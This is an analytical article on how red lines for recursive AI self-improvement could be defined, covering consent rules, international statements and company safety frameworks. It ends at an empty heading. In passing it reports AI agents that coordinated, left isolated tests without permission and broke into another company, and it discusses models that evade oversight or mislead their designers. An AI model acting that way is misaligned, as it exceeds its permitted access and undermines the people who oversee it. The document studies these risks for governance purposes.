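# Red lines for recursive self-improvement in AI: where a line could be drawn and how the proposals compare

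## What recursive self-improvement is and what a red line consists of

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and was mostly speculative for decades. By 2026 it had become a practical matter, and the largest AI companies were publishing measurements of how much of their research their own models carry out. Many researchers and lawmakers, and some people inside the companies, want a red line for RSI, meaning a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a large response from developers or governments, such as a halt to training. They disagree about what to measure and where to set the limit, partly because they use one term for several different things.

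### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, explained how this could happen. He imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

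Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge responded to that condition in *Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

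Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats every human at everything, whereas companies today use models for AI research long before that point. It also doesn't settle how large each improvement would be or how long each would take. The philosopher Toby Ord takes up these questions of size and speed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), noting that Good's conclusion depends on repetition, with one AI creating a second and the second creating a third. Ord uses "RSI" for any such chain, whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether it leads to runaway growth in capabilities, only speeds up progress by some multiple, or soon stops producing gains.

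### Four things under one name

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reported that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. The same article quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In the broad sense, then, RSI is not new. But Thickstun is describing AI assistance, in which a person decides what to do and does most of the work with a model's help.

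Automated AI research goes further, since the AI does work that human researchers and engineers used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

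Automation of this kind need not be recursive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's model, Claude, must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times. This is a kind of research, and Claude is far better at it than people are, but the small model being trained does no research, so the speedup does not feed back into further improvements. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on applying improvement loops to safety, follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in distinguishing recursive self-improvement from self-modification and from improvement within a fixed algorithm. Recursion requires each new version to be better at improving the versions after it.

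Full recursive self-improvement is the stage at which AI designs, trains and tests its successors without humans directing the work. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in roughly this sense, for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached this stage. Some researchers would rather nobody aimed for it. Weston and Foerster propose building systems that are good at doing research with people in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They expect this approach to be safer and easier to achieve.

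*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists four frictions that could prevent an explosion even if AI did all the research: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, a few tasks may resist automation, and some steps simply take time. Full RSI could therefore arrive without an explosion. An explosion without full RSI also seems possible, because a company whose staff still chose the research directions might speed up enormously if AI did everything else fast enough. A limit on autonomy and a limit on speed would then apply to different events, and a company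 could cross either one first.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its day, starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's design, a new source of data, or a better way of training. Engineers turn an idea into code and prepare the data and the machines. Researchers then run experiments, usually on models much smaller than the one they want to build, because a full-size trial costs too much. They have to judge whether a gain at small scale will hold at large scale. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how well small experiments can predict this.

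The changes that survive go into a large training run, which can last three months or more. The model then goes through further training, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Staff evaluate the model for ability and safety during and after training. The company may then release the model, but it can also use it beforehand in its own research, which completes the loop because the model is then helping to develop its successors.

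The research group Epoch AI drew up a finer list of the tasks in AI research because O*NET, the standard database of occupations, describes them too broadly to track automation. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by this list, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Anthropic uses only two categories, engineering and research. Both companies report a gap between execution and planning. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents produce.

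Speeding up one step also tends to move the delay to another. When Claude began to write more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck. The placement of a red line therefore matters, because each proposed line affects a different part of the process. A cap on computing power affects experiments and training runs, a human approval requirement mainly affects deciding and launching, and a waiting period affects internal use. A line on the wrong step may leave the other steps free to speed up.

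### Why people want a line here

The case for a red line rests mainly on what could go wrong around RSI. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, remarks that the RSI threshold is not dangerous in itself, and that the fear is of RSI combined with a loss of human control. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the occasions and the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from what its makers intended) could "poison" the development of its successors. They point to an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to isolated cybersecurity tests, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were not building a successor, so the incident is evidence about weak containment more than about RSI. Faster progress would make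 such failures harder to correct. Ord expects capabilities to pull ahead of safety research and of society's ability to respond, with larger jumps between releases and less chance to learn from moderately capable models. Faster progress would also widen the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind, and Chan and colleagues fear that checks on power would fail if one company or state could vastly out-think the others. They call all these effects uncertain and allow that AI might speed up safety work too, but they want preparations in place beforehand because an explosion in AI capabilities would move faster than normal policymaking. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects in *An Alien Mind* that the present speed of progress will continue into RSI, and worries that "no one is prepared" for the consequences.

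### The trouble with "self"

A red line needs a clearly defined target, and the critic Eryk Salvaggio doubts that recursive self-improvement provides one. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the term refers to. Salvaggio attributes recent gains largely to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics. Each gain depends on an automatic signal that replaces human judgment on a particular task, so it doesn't show that the model is getting better at everything else its own improvement would require. Agents with the same training also lack variety, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into noise.

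Salvaggio supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly stopped producing progress.

The usual reply is that recursive self-improvement does not require a single system that improves itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "self" only in a structural sense, and counts it as recursive improvement when, for example, AI produces better training data for the next generation of models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure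 without any one program rewriting itself, but adds that AI assistance alone does not amount to sustained recursive self-improvement. On this view, the "self" that improves is the whole organisation, including its staff and computers.

That answers the objection to the word, but not Salvaggio's doubt about judgment, on which the evidence is mixed. Anthropic set Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so this was the kind of work Salvaggio would expect agents to do well, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Salvaggio seems to underrate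 the fact that an organisation can supply the missing judgment from its own staff and still go faster with each model. The doubt is a much stronger argument against full RSI arriving soon than against a loop that includes people.

A red line that applies only to a single model editing itself would not cover a company in which a few hundred people and many thousands of agents improve the models together. Whoever drafts the line therefore has to define what counts as part of the system.

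### The parts of a red line

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many decision makers already treat AI self-improvement as a red line. What a ban on "recursive self-improvement" would cover depends on the definition. Under Thickstun's usage, it would forbid something developers have done for years, while under Anthropic's it would forbid something no company has yet achieved. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The trigger consists of an indicator, a threshold and the evidence for them, and a red line must also specify the response.

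Here is an invented line, simpler than most real proposals. *If a company finishes a new model less than sixty days after finishing the model that helped to build it, the company must stop using AI agents for research until an outside auditor finds that its staff can explain how the two models differ.*

The indicator is the quantity someone watches, in this case the generation time, which runs from one improved model to the next model built with its help. The threshold is the value at which the line is drawn, here sixty days. What counts as a new model matters more than whether the threshold is sixty days or fifty. If only complete training runs count, and these take three months or more, a company might speed up a great deal before it came near the line. But developers can also improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and if every refined version counts, a company could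 cross the line during ordinary work.

The example is also weak because generation time is a lagging indicator, which can be measured only once the second model exists. A leading indicator, such as a test of whether a model can run a long research project alone, changes before the danger arrives. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly notes that regulators can have a capability tested before release, but can enforce a rule about use only after misconduct or harm. With RSI, even a test before release may come too late, because developers can start using a model internally before they release it.

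Evidence is the information that shows the indicator's current level. For the invented line, it would be dated training records and logs of which models worked on what, all held by the company. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen inside a company without outsiders seeing it. They suggest mandatory reporting and independent auditors, perhaps working inside the company. Without such measures, a line binds only companies that choose to report crossing it.

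The response can be mild or severe. Ord's list of possible restrictions runs from careful monitoring and meaningful human control to monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. Even a severe response can leave some research unrestricted. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the total barely changed. The restriction applied only to Astra, and it may have served its purpose. The invented line has a similar gap, because it stops the agents but leaves the company's computers available for experiments that people design.

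The judge decides whether the company has crossed the line and when the response may end. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, then restarted some workloads under stronger controls while others stayed paused. OpenAI itself decided whether a pause was necessary, what it covered and when it could end. An outside auditor would be more independent, though how much that helped would depend largely on who paid the auditor and whether the auditor could read the logs.

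Drafters can easily leave out the condition for lifting the response. Without it, a pause either lasts forever or ends when the company loses patience. The invented line requires that staff be able to explain how the new model differs from the old one. If agents made most of the changes, staff may need those same agents to explain them, and the auditor would have to decide whether such an explanation meets the condition.

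## Lines that require a human to approve or direct the work

The oldest and simplest proposed red line is a consent rule, which forbids an AI to improve itself or build a successor unless a human agrees. Checking compliance means finding out whether a person with the authority to refuse approved the work, and doesn't require estimating how capable the next model will be. Most of the disagreement is about what exactly the person approves, and whether approval is worth requiring if it is always given.

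### The Beijing statement

*Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post, was early to raise the question of what a law against "dangerous AI" should prohibit. It offered only a list of possible danger signs. One was instability, since a system that keeps learning and can improve itself is harder to predict than one that engineers train only once.

Two years later, in March 2024, Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group agreed on five red lines and published them in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the line on self-improvement, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater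 abilities", so it applies to a model that builds a separate successor as well as to one that edits itself.

Read strictly, the wording prohibits an ability, so a model that could improve itself unaided would break the rule even if nobody ever let it try. On a looser reading, even a skilled model lacks this ability if it cannot reach its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the company's computers. To comply with the strict reading, developers would have to keep their models bad at AI research, and they are clearly doing the opposite. The looser reading requires only good security, which can fail, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

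"Assistance" requires a person to contribute something as well as agree. The statement doesn't specify how much. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for Anthropic's safety-research agents, which might or might not count as assistance. The statement also doesn't specify which human has to approve. A researcher on the project, the company's board or a government regulator would each qualify, and they have very different reasons to agree.

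The scientists were clearer about the burden of proof. They wanted developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through tests or mathematical proofs, and they wanted the methods for this ready before there was a serious risk of a crossing. Another of the five lines prohibits systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. This supports the consent rule, because approval means little if the system can deceive the person who gives it.

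On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the officials responded with enthusiasm, which did not commit them to anything.

### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the civil-society groups French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

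The Global Call does not endorse any particular line, and its organisers leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. One of their examples is a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which they present as the consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. Compared with the Beijing wording, this example adds "significantly", which allows small improvements without authorization. It also drops "assistance", the only word that required a human to take part in the work, so authorization alone would be enough. Both changes make the line easier for a company to accept.

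The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of lines at the India AI summit in February 2026, that a UN dialogue in Geneva would refine them in July, and that a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would open the way to treaty talks by December. In the first six months they held six workshops in five countries. The same six kinds of risk came up at each, including loss of control, but self-improvement was not listed separately. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also has a chapter on loss of control but no separate chapter on self-improvement.

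Governments have since moved towards the general idea of human control. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the signatories want AI to remain under human direction. They also want UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when capabilities cross agreed thresholds, but nobody has agreed on those thresholds yet.

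Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the call but wanted stricter limits. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he supported a demand from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers have made it safe. This goes further than a consent rule because a company could not lift the limit by getting someone to approve the work.

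In November, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed policymakers, researchers and developers to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That schedule would end almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. In early December 2026, governments were still promising to look for common rules, and the deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the signatories wanted.

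### What a person would approve

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that any account of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much humans are involved and at which points. A red line must specify this too. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes RSI as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor with no human involved. A drafter could require human involvement at any of these steps, either for every small change or only for the largest decisions.

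The most fine-grained line requires a person to approve each code change. Anthropic's models already write more than 80% of the code that the company merges, so the volume of changes is a problem. Suppose a company's agents submit 2,000 changes a day. If each change takes fifteen minutes to review, the company needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If the agents become ten times as productive, it needs about 625. Each reviewer would also see only a fragment of the work, and might approve a hundred harmless-looking changes that together alter how the next model learns.

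Approving each experiment gives the person a better view, because an experiment has a purpose that someone can question. It's also close to what companies do now. Scribner reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026, describes a similar division of labour across the industry, in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A rule at this level would therefore change little for companies today, and would begin to restrict them only when they wanted agents to choose the research programme. The number of approvals is again a problem, because if agents run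 thousands of small experiments a week, people will end up approving them in batches, and the rule will have to set a maximum batch size.

Large training runs are far fewer, and they cost so much that somebody senior has to authorise them anyway. A careful review of a week or two would add little to the total time. Approval for these runs is probably the easiest to enforce, but it doesn't cover work done between them, such as further training or better tools for a finished model.

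The coarsest option is a single approval for the whole process. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats starting recursive self-improvement as a single decision and uses game theory to analyse how one party should choose when another faces the same choice. A company that expects its rival to start regardless has less reason to hold back, however worried its own approvers are. Conitzer also argues that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about likely outcomes, so the approvers would have little to base their decision on.

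A single approval also needs a recognisable starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, expects RSI to emerge through many improvements to models, the tools around them and the systems that connect them, rather than through a single breakthrough. If that's right, a company could be well into the process before anyone asked for permission. Requiring approval for each large training run avoids this problem, since everyone can tell when a run begins, and it seems the best choice if a drafter can have only one consent rule.

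### Telling self-improvement from ordinary development

Critics of the consent rule object that AI already improves AI in ordinary development. Models write research code, help design chips and grade other models' answers during training, and large models produce training examples for smaller ones. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary on how to regulate RSI, gives two cases. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to generate candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and keeps the better ones. The company applied it to chip design and AI training. In February 2026 OpenAI said early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped monitor and debug the model's own training. If both count as self-improvement, a ban would outlaw much of the industry's normal work.

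The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a consent rule. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose these projects and worked on them, so both cases would pass the Beijing test of approval and assistance. A rule that forbids nothing companies do today can still be useful, because a red line is supposed to lie ahead of current practice. But this is true only if the rule specifies how much human involvement is enough. Otherwise a company can gradually remove people from the work and claim at each step that its development is still ordinary.

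Another reply is to separate improvement from recursion. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), counts repeated optimization as recursive only if it also makes the system better at producing later gains. A rule based on this test would require special approval for changing how agents select and test research ideas, but not for making a chip more efficient by itself. Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

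The distinction is sound but hard to apply in advance. A faster training program looks like routine engineering, but it also lets the company train the next research agent sooner. Developers may not know which changes will feed back into research until they've used the new model for a while.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to turn the distinction into guidance. In August 2026 it announced a project with the Future of Life Institute and an initial grant of $875,000. According to its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The project is meant to work with developers, independent evaluators and government safety bodies to find such thresholds.

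Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, previously worked on setting risk thresholds for frontier AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In December 2026, her article *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* began a series on how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter if, as the institute expects, RSI grows out of the tools and systems around a model as much as out of the model itself. The same model might then need no special approval as a coding assistant, but extensive approval when it can launch training runs and judge their results.

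### When approval is a formality

A drafter who wants to avoid restricting ordinary development may limit the line to fully autonomous improvement. A company can then comply by having an employee approve whatever the agents propose. Such approval barely slows an intelligence explosion, especially at a company desperate to beat its rivals.

A required human review limits how fast agents can improve themselves, because a cycle of improvement can never be shorter than the review. Suppose agents need 30 days to produce an improved version of themselves and people then spend three days reviewing it. Each cycle takes 33 days, and the review accounts for little of that time. If the agents become ten times as fast, a cycle takes six days, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of only 5.5. Even if the agents needed no time at all, a cycle would still take three days. A ten-second review would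 add practically no delay and so give practically no protection.

The objection holds if the rule sets no minimum for what an approval must involve. The obvious fix is to require a minimum review time, which would also make the consent rule a speed limit. That would limit the number of cycles but not the size of each improvement, so a company could pack more changes into every request. The rule would also need to limit what one approval can cover.

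Another reply is to set a default for unclear evidence. The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reviewer must refuse unless the developer makes a convincing case, and a reviewer who approves everything is visibly failing to do the job. An outside auditor could check how often reviewers refuse, or slip in faulty proposals to see whether they notice. Neither check is possible if the rule requires only a signature.

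The Huxiu commentary suggests breaking up the loop so that no system both makes a change and judges it. It proposes four "gates". The first restricts how far a system may modify itself or do original research, the second controls its access to key resources, and the third prevents the same system from running every stage from proposal to evaluation. The fourth requires humans to approve all major changes at deployment. The human approver can then rely on a test that the system under review did not run. A weakness is that "deployment" might mean only public release, so the fourth gate would have to cover internal use as well.

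Even a weak approval leaves a record and a person who is answerable for it. Huxiu's commentary adds tamper-proof logs, clear personal responsibility and liability insurance, which would give the person who signs a reason to read the proposal first. That person may still not understand it, and this problem gets worse as agents do more of the work. A consent rule also preserves the ability to stop, because a company that has kept people at a few decision points can refuse the next step without first working out where to intervene. That seems to me a better argument for the rule than its effect on speed, which depends almost entirely on details that neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call supplies.

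### Levels of control

Besides approving the work, humans can direct it by deciding what needs improving and how. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposes a five-level scale of how much an AI decides about its own improvement. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that humans designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, how to adapt after deployment. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that development at the lower levels remains largely human-led.

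The researchers sorted 491 papers by this scale. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, 18.7% at Levels 3 and 4, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. These figures describe the kinds of method that researchers study and don't measure how powerful the resulting systems are. A small experiment in which a program rewrites its own search procedure could be at Level 5, while a far more capable commercial model is at Level 2. Achieving sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remains an open problem.

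A line at Level 2 would cover much ordinary research, since finding and fixing a model's weaknesses is much of what developers want agents for. Level 3 is a more natural place to require human direction, because there the AI begins to set the agenda. At Level 4, the system keeps changing after release, so approval of the released version no longer covers what people are using. Level 5 comes closest to recursion in Wen's sense, but a flat ban there would cover the research already published at that level, however small the systems involved. The ban would need a condition on scale, such as applying only to frontier models.

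The scale also doesn't measure whether a person approved the work. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system under those controls could satisfy the Global Call's example line, while a Level 2 system that upgrades itself without permission could break it. A drafter has to specify which decisions the AI may make and which of those a person must approve.

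The Huxiu commentary sets out its own five tiers of automation, separate from the researchers' levels, and attaches a rule to each.

| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and modifies its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside testing |
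| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Carries out full RSI | No unsupervised development in principle; the strictest safeguards and a joint international evaluation for every experiment |

The tiers let ordinary development continue and bring in outsiders at Tier 3, well before full RSI. This improves on a single consent rule, under which approval from a company's own project manager counts as much as approval from an international panel. The weak point is the boundary between Tiers 3 and 4. A company would need a special licence once AI did "most" of the work, so companies would have a strong incentive to measure AI's share in a way that kept them in Tier 3.

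## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks and the tests behind them

A red line can also depend on what a model can do, regardless of who approved the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have lines of this kind in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and describe how the company will respond when a model reaches it. All three frameworks count skill at AI research and development (AI R&D) as a danger in its own right, alongside skills such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves, run most of the tests and judge the results.

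### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had its present thresholds since April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws in May 2026, it said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and made three smaller revisions by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). Their thresholds for AI research are as follows.

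| Company | Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a new model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
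| Google | Automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
| Anthropic | AI R&D | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018–2024 |

Anthropic's line is at an acceleration factor of 2, and the speed part of OpenAI's Critical line is at 5. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would have crossed Anthropic's line but still be well short of OpenAI's. Anthropic measures against the average pace since 2018 and OpenAI against the pace in 2024, so if progress in 2024 was already faster than that average, the two lines are even further apart. Google uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, which could mean either factor.

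OpenAI also requires the higher speed to last. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, completed in four weeks. At that pace, the company could advance about three generations in three months before meeting this half of the definition. The other half, the superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework has no criterion for telling such a system from one that is superhuman in a narrow way. The objection is fair, since Claude already beats skilled people by a wide margin at speeding up training code, and nobody would call it a superhuman research scientist on that basis.

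Google's acceleration threshold, as worded, is met only after a model has been used to speed up AI development. The automation threshold is about ability, so a company could in principle test for it in advance. But "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the second is much harder to meet. The cost condition is also odd for a red line, because a model that could replace a research team at five times the team's cost would fall below the threshold. A company in a close race might be willing to pay that much, and the price of running a given model tends to fall.

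Anthropic changed how it measures the speed of AI progress in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The second version used effective computing power, which accounts for better training methods as well as more hardware. By the company's estimate, this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. The February 2026 version also referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic rejected that reading and specified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, which is closer to what people fear but harder to quantify. Researchers can double their output while progress speeds up much less, because their experiments still have to wait for computing power, so the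 clarified threshold is probably harder to reach than a doubling of productivity.

Google has a third threshold, below the other two. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's approach to misaligned models as still exploratory in late 2025. Version 3.1 of the framework combines that risk with AI research and adds a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google then conducts periodic risk assessments that cover internal use. This threshold is closer to the combination Scribner described, of RSI with a loss of human control, than a threshold for research skill alone.

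### What a crossing triggers

Google's most specific response is protection against theft. For the acceleration threshold, it recommends the third of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute, with measures such as preventing any employee acting alone from accessing the model's weights. For the automation threshold, it recommends the fourth level, which isolates the weights further. Google reasons that a thief with enough computing power could quickly use such a model to build far stronger ones. It adds that the whole field must adopt the fourth level, and allows itself weaker security if that matches what other companies give similar models.

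Theft is only part of the problem with RSI, since the company that built the model can start an intelligence explosion itself. For this Google has a second set of measures, including monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). They apply before a public release and before internal uses that Google considers high-risk, but not before "further development". A model that had crossed the threshold could thus be trained further as long as its weights were secure. It could also work as a research agent on its successor without a safety case, unless Google classed that use as high-risk. This is a large exemption for a line on self-improvement, because such a line is meant to limit further development.

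OpenAI's response is stricter on paper. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for self-improvement the High level also requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. The forum post's criticism is that the framework never defines these safeguards. OpenAI would therefore write the condition for ending its own halt, and the halt could be very short.

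The nearest precedent is OpenAI's restriction on Astra, which it imposed because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, which is how the Beijing scientists wanted the burden of proof to work. But work on the model continued under tighter security, and the same might well happen after a Critical finding on self-improvement.

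Each framework also makes some allowance for rivals. Google's allowance is its comparison with other companies' security. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly and stays more careful than the competitor. Anthropic's rewritten policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and competition is also a large part of its reason for giving up a much stronger promise.

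### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic could deploy or even store a new model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards could not be put in place immediately, Anthropic had to reduce the risk by other means until they were, and pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the company's security was good enough. According to a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

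Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework on 24 February 2026 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The company now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which include a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports that estimate the danger from all its deployed models together. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and to add transparency and accountability. In April the company added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but this commits it to nothing because any company is free to do the same.

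The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good. Anthropic writes that it could stop at once, but that this would mostly change who was in front, and might make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It expects to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. This is a serious argument about rivals, but it leaves out how a fixed promise affects the company that makes it. Staff who know that a certain result will stop training have a reason to get the safeguards ready early, and managers who want to continue must break a published rule instead of just reaching a convenient judgement.

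Anthropic's old promise was never tested for AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. So nobody knows whether the company would have stopped. The remaining threshold is hardly a red line, because the company has a duty to assess and report but no fixed response.

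### Who makes the decision

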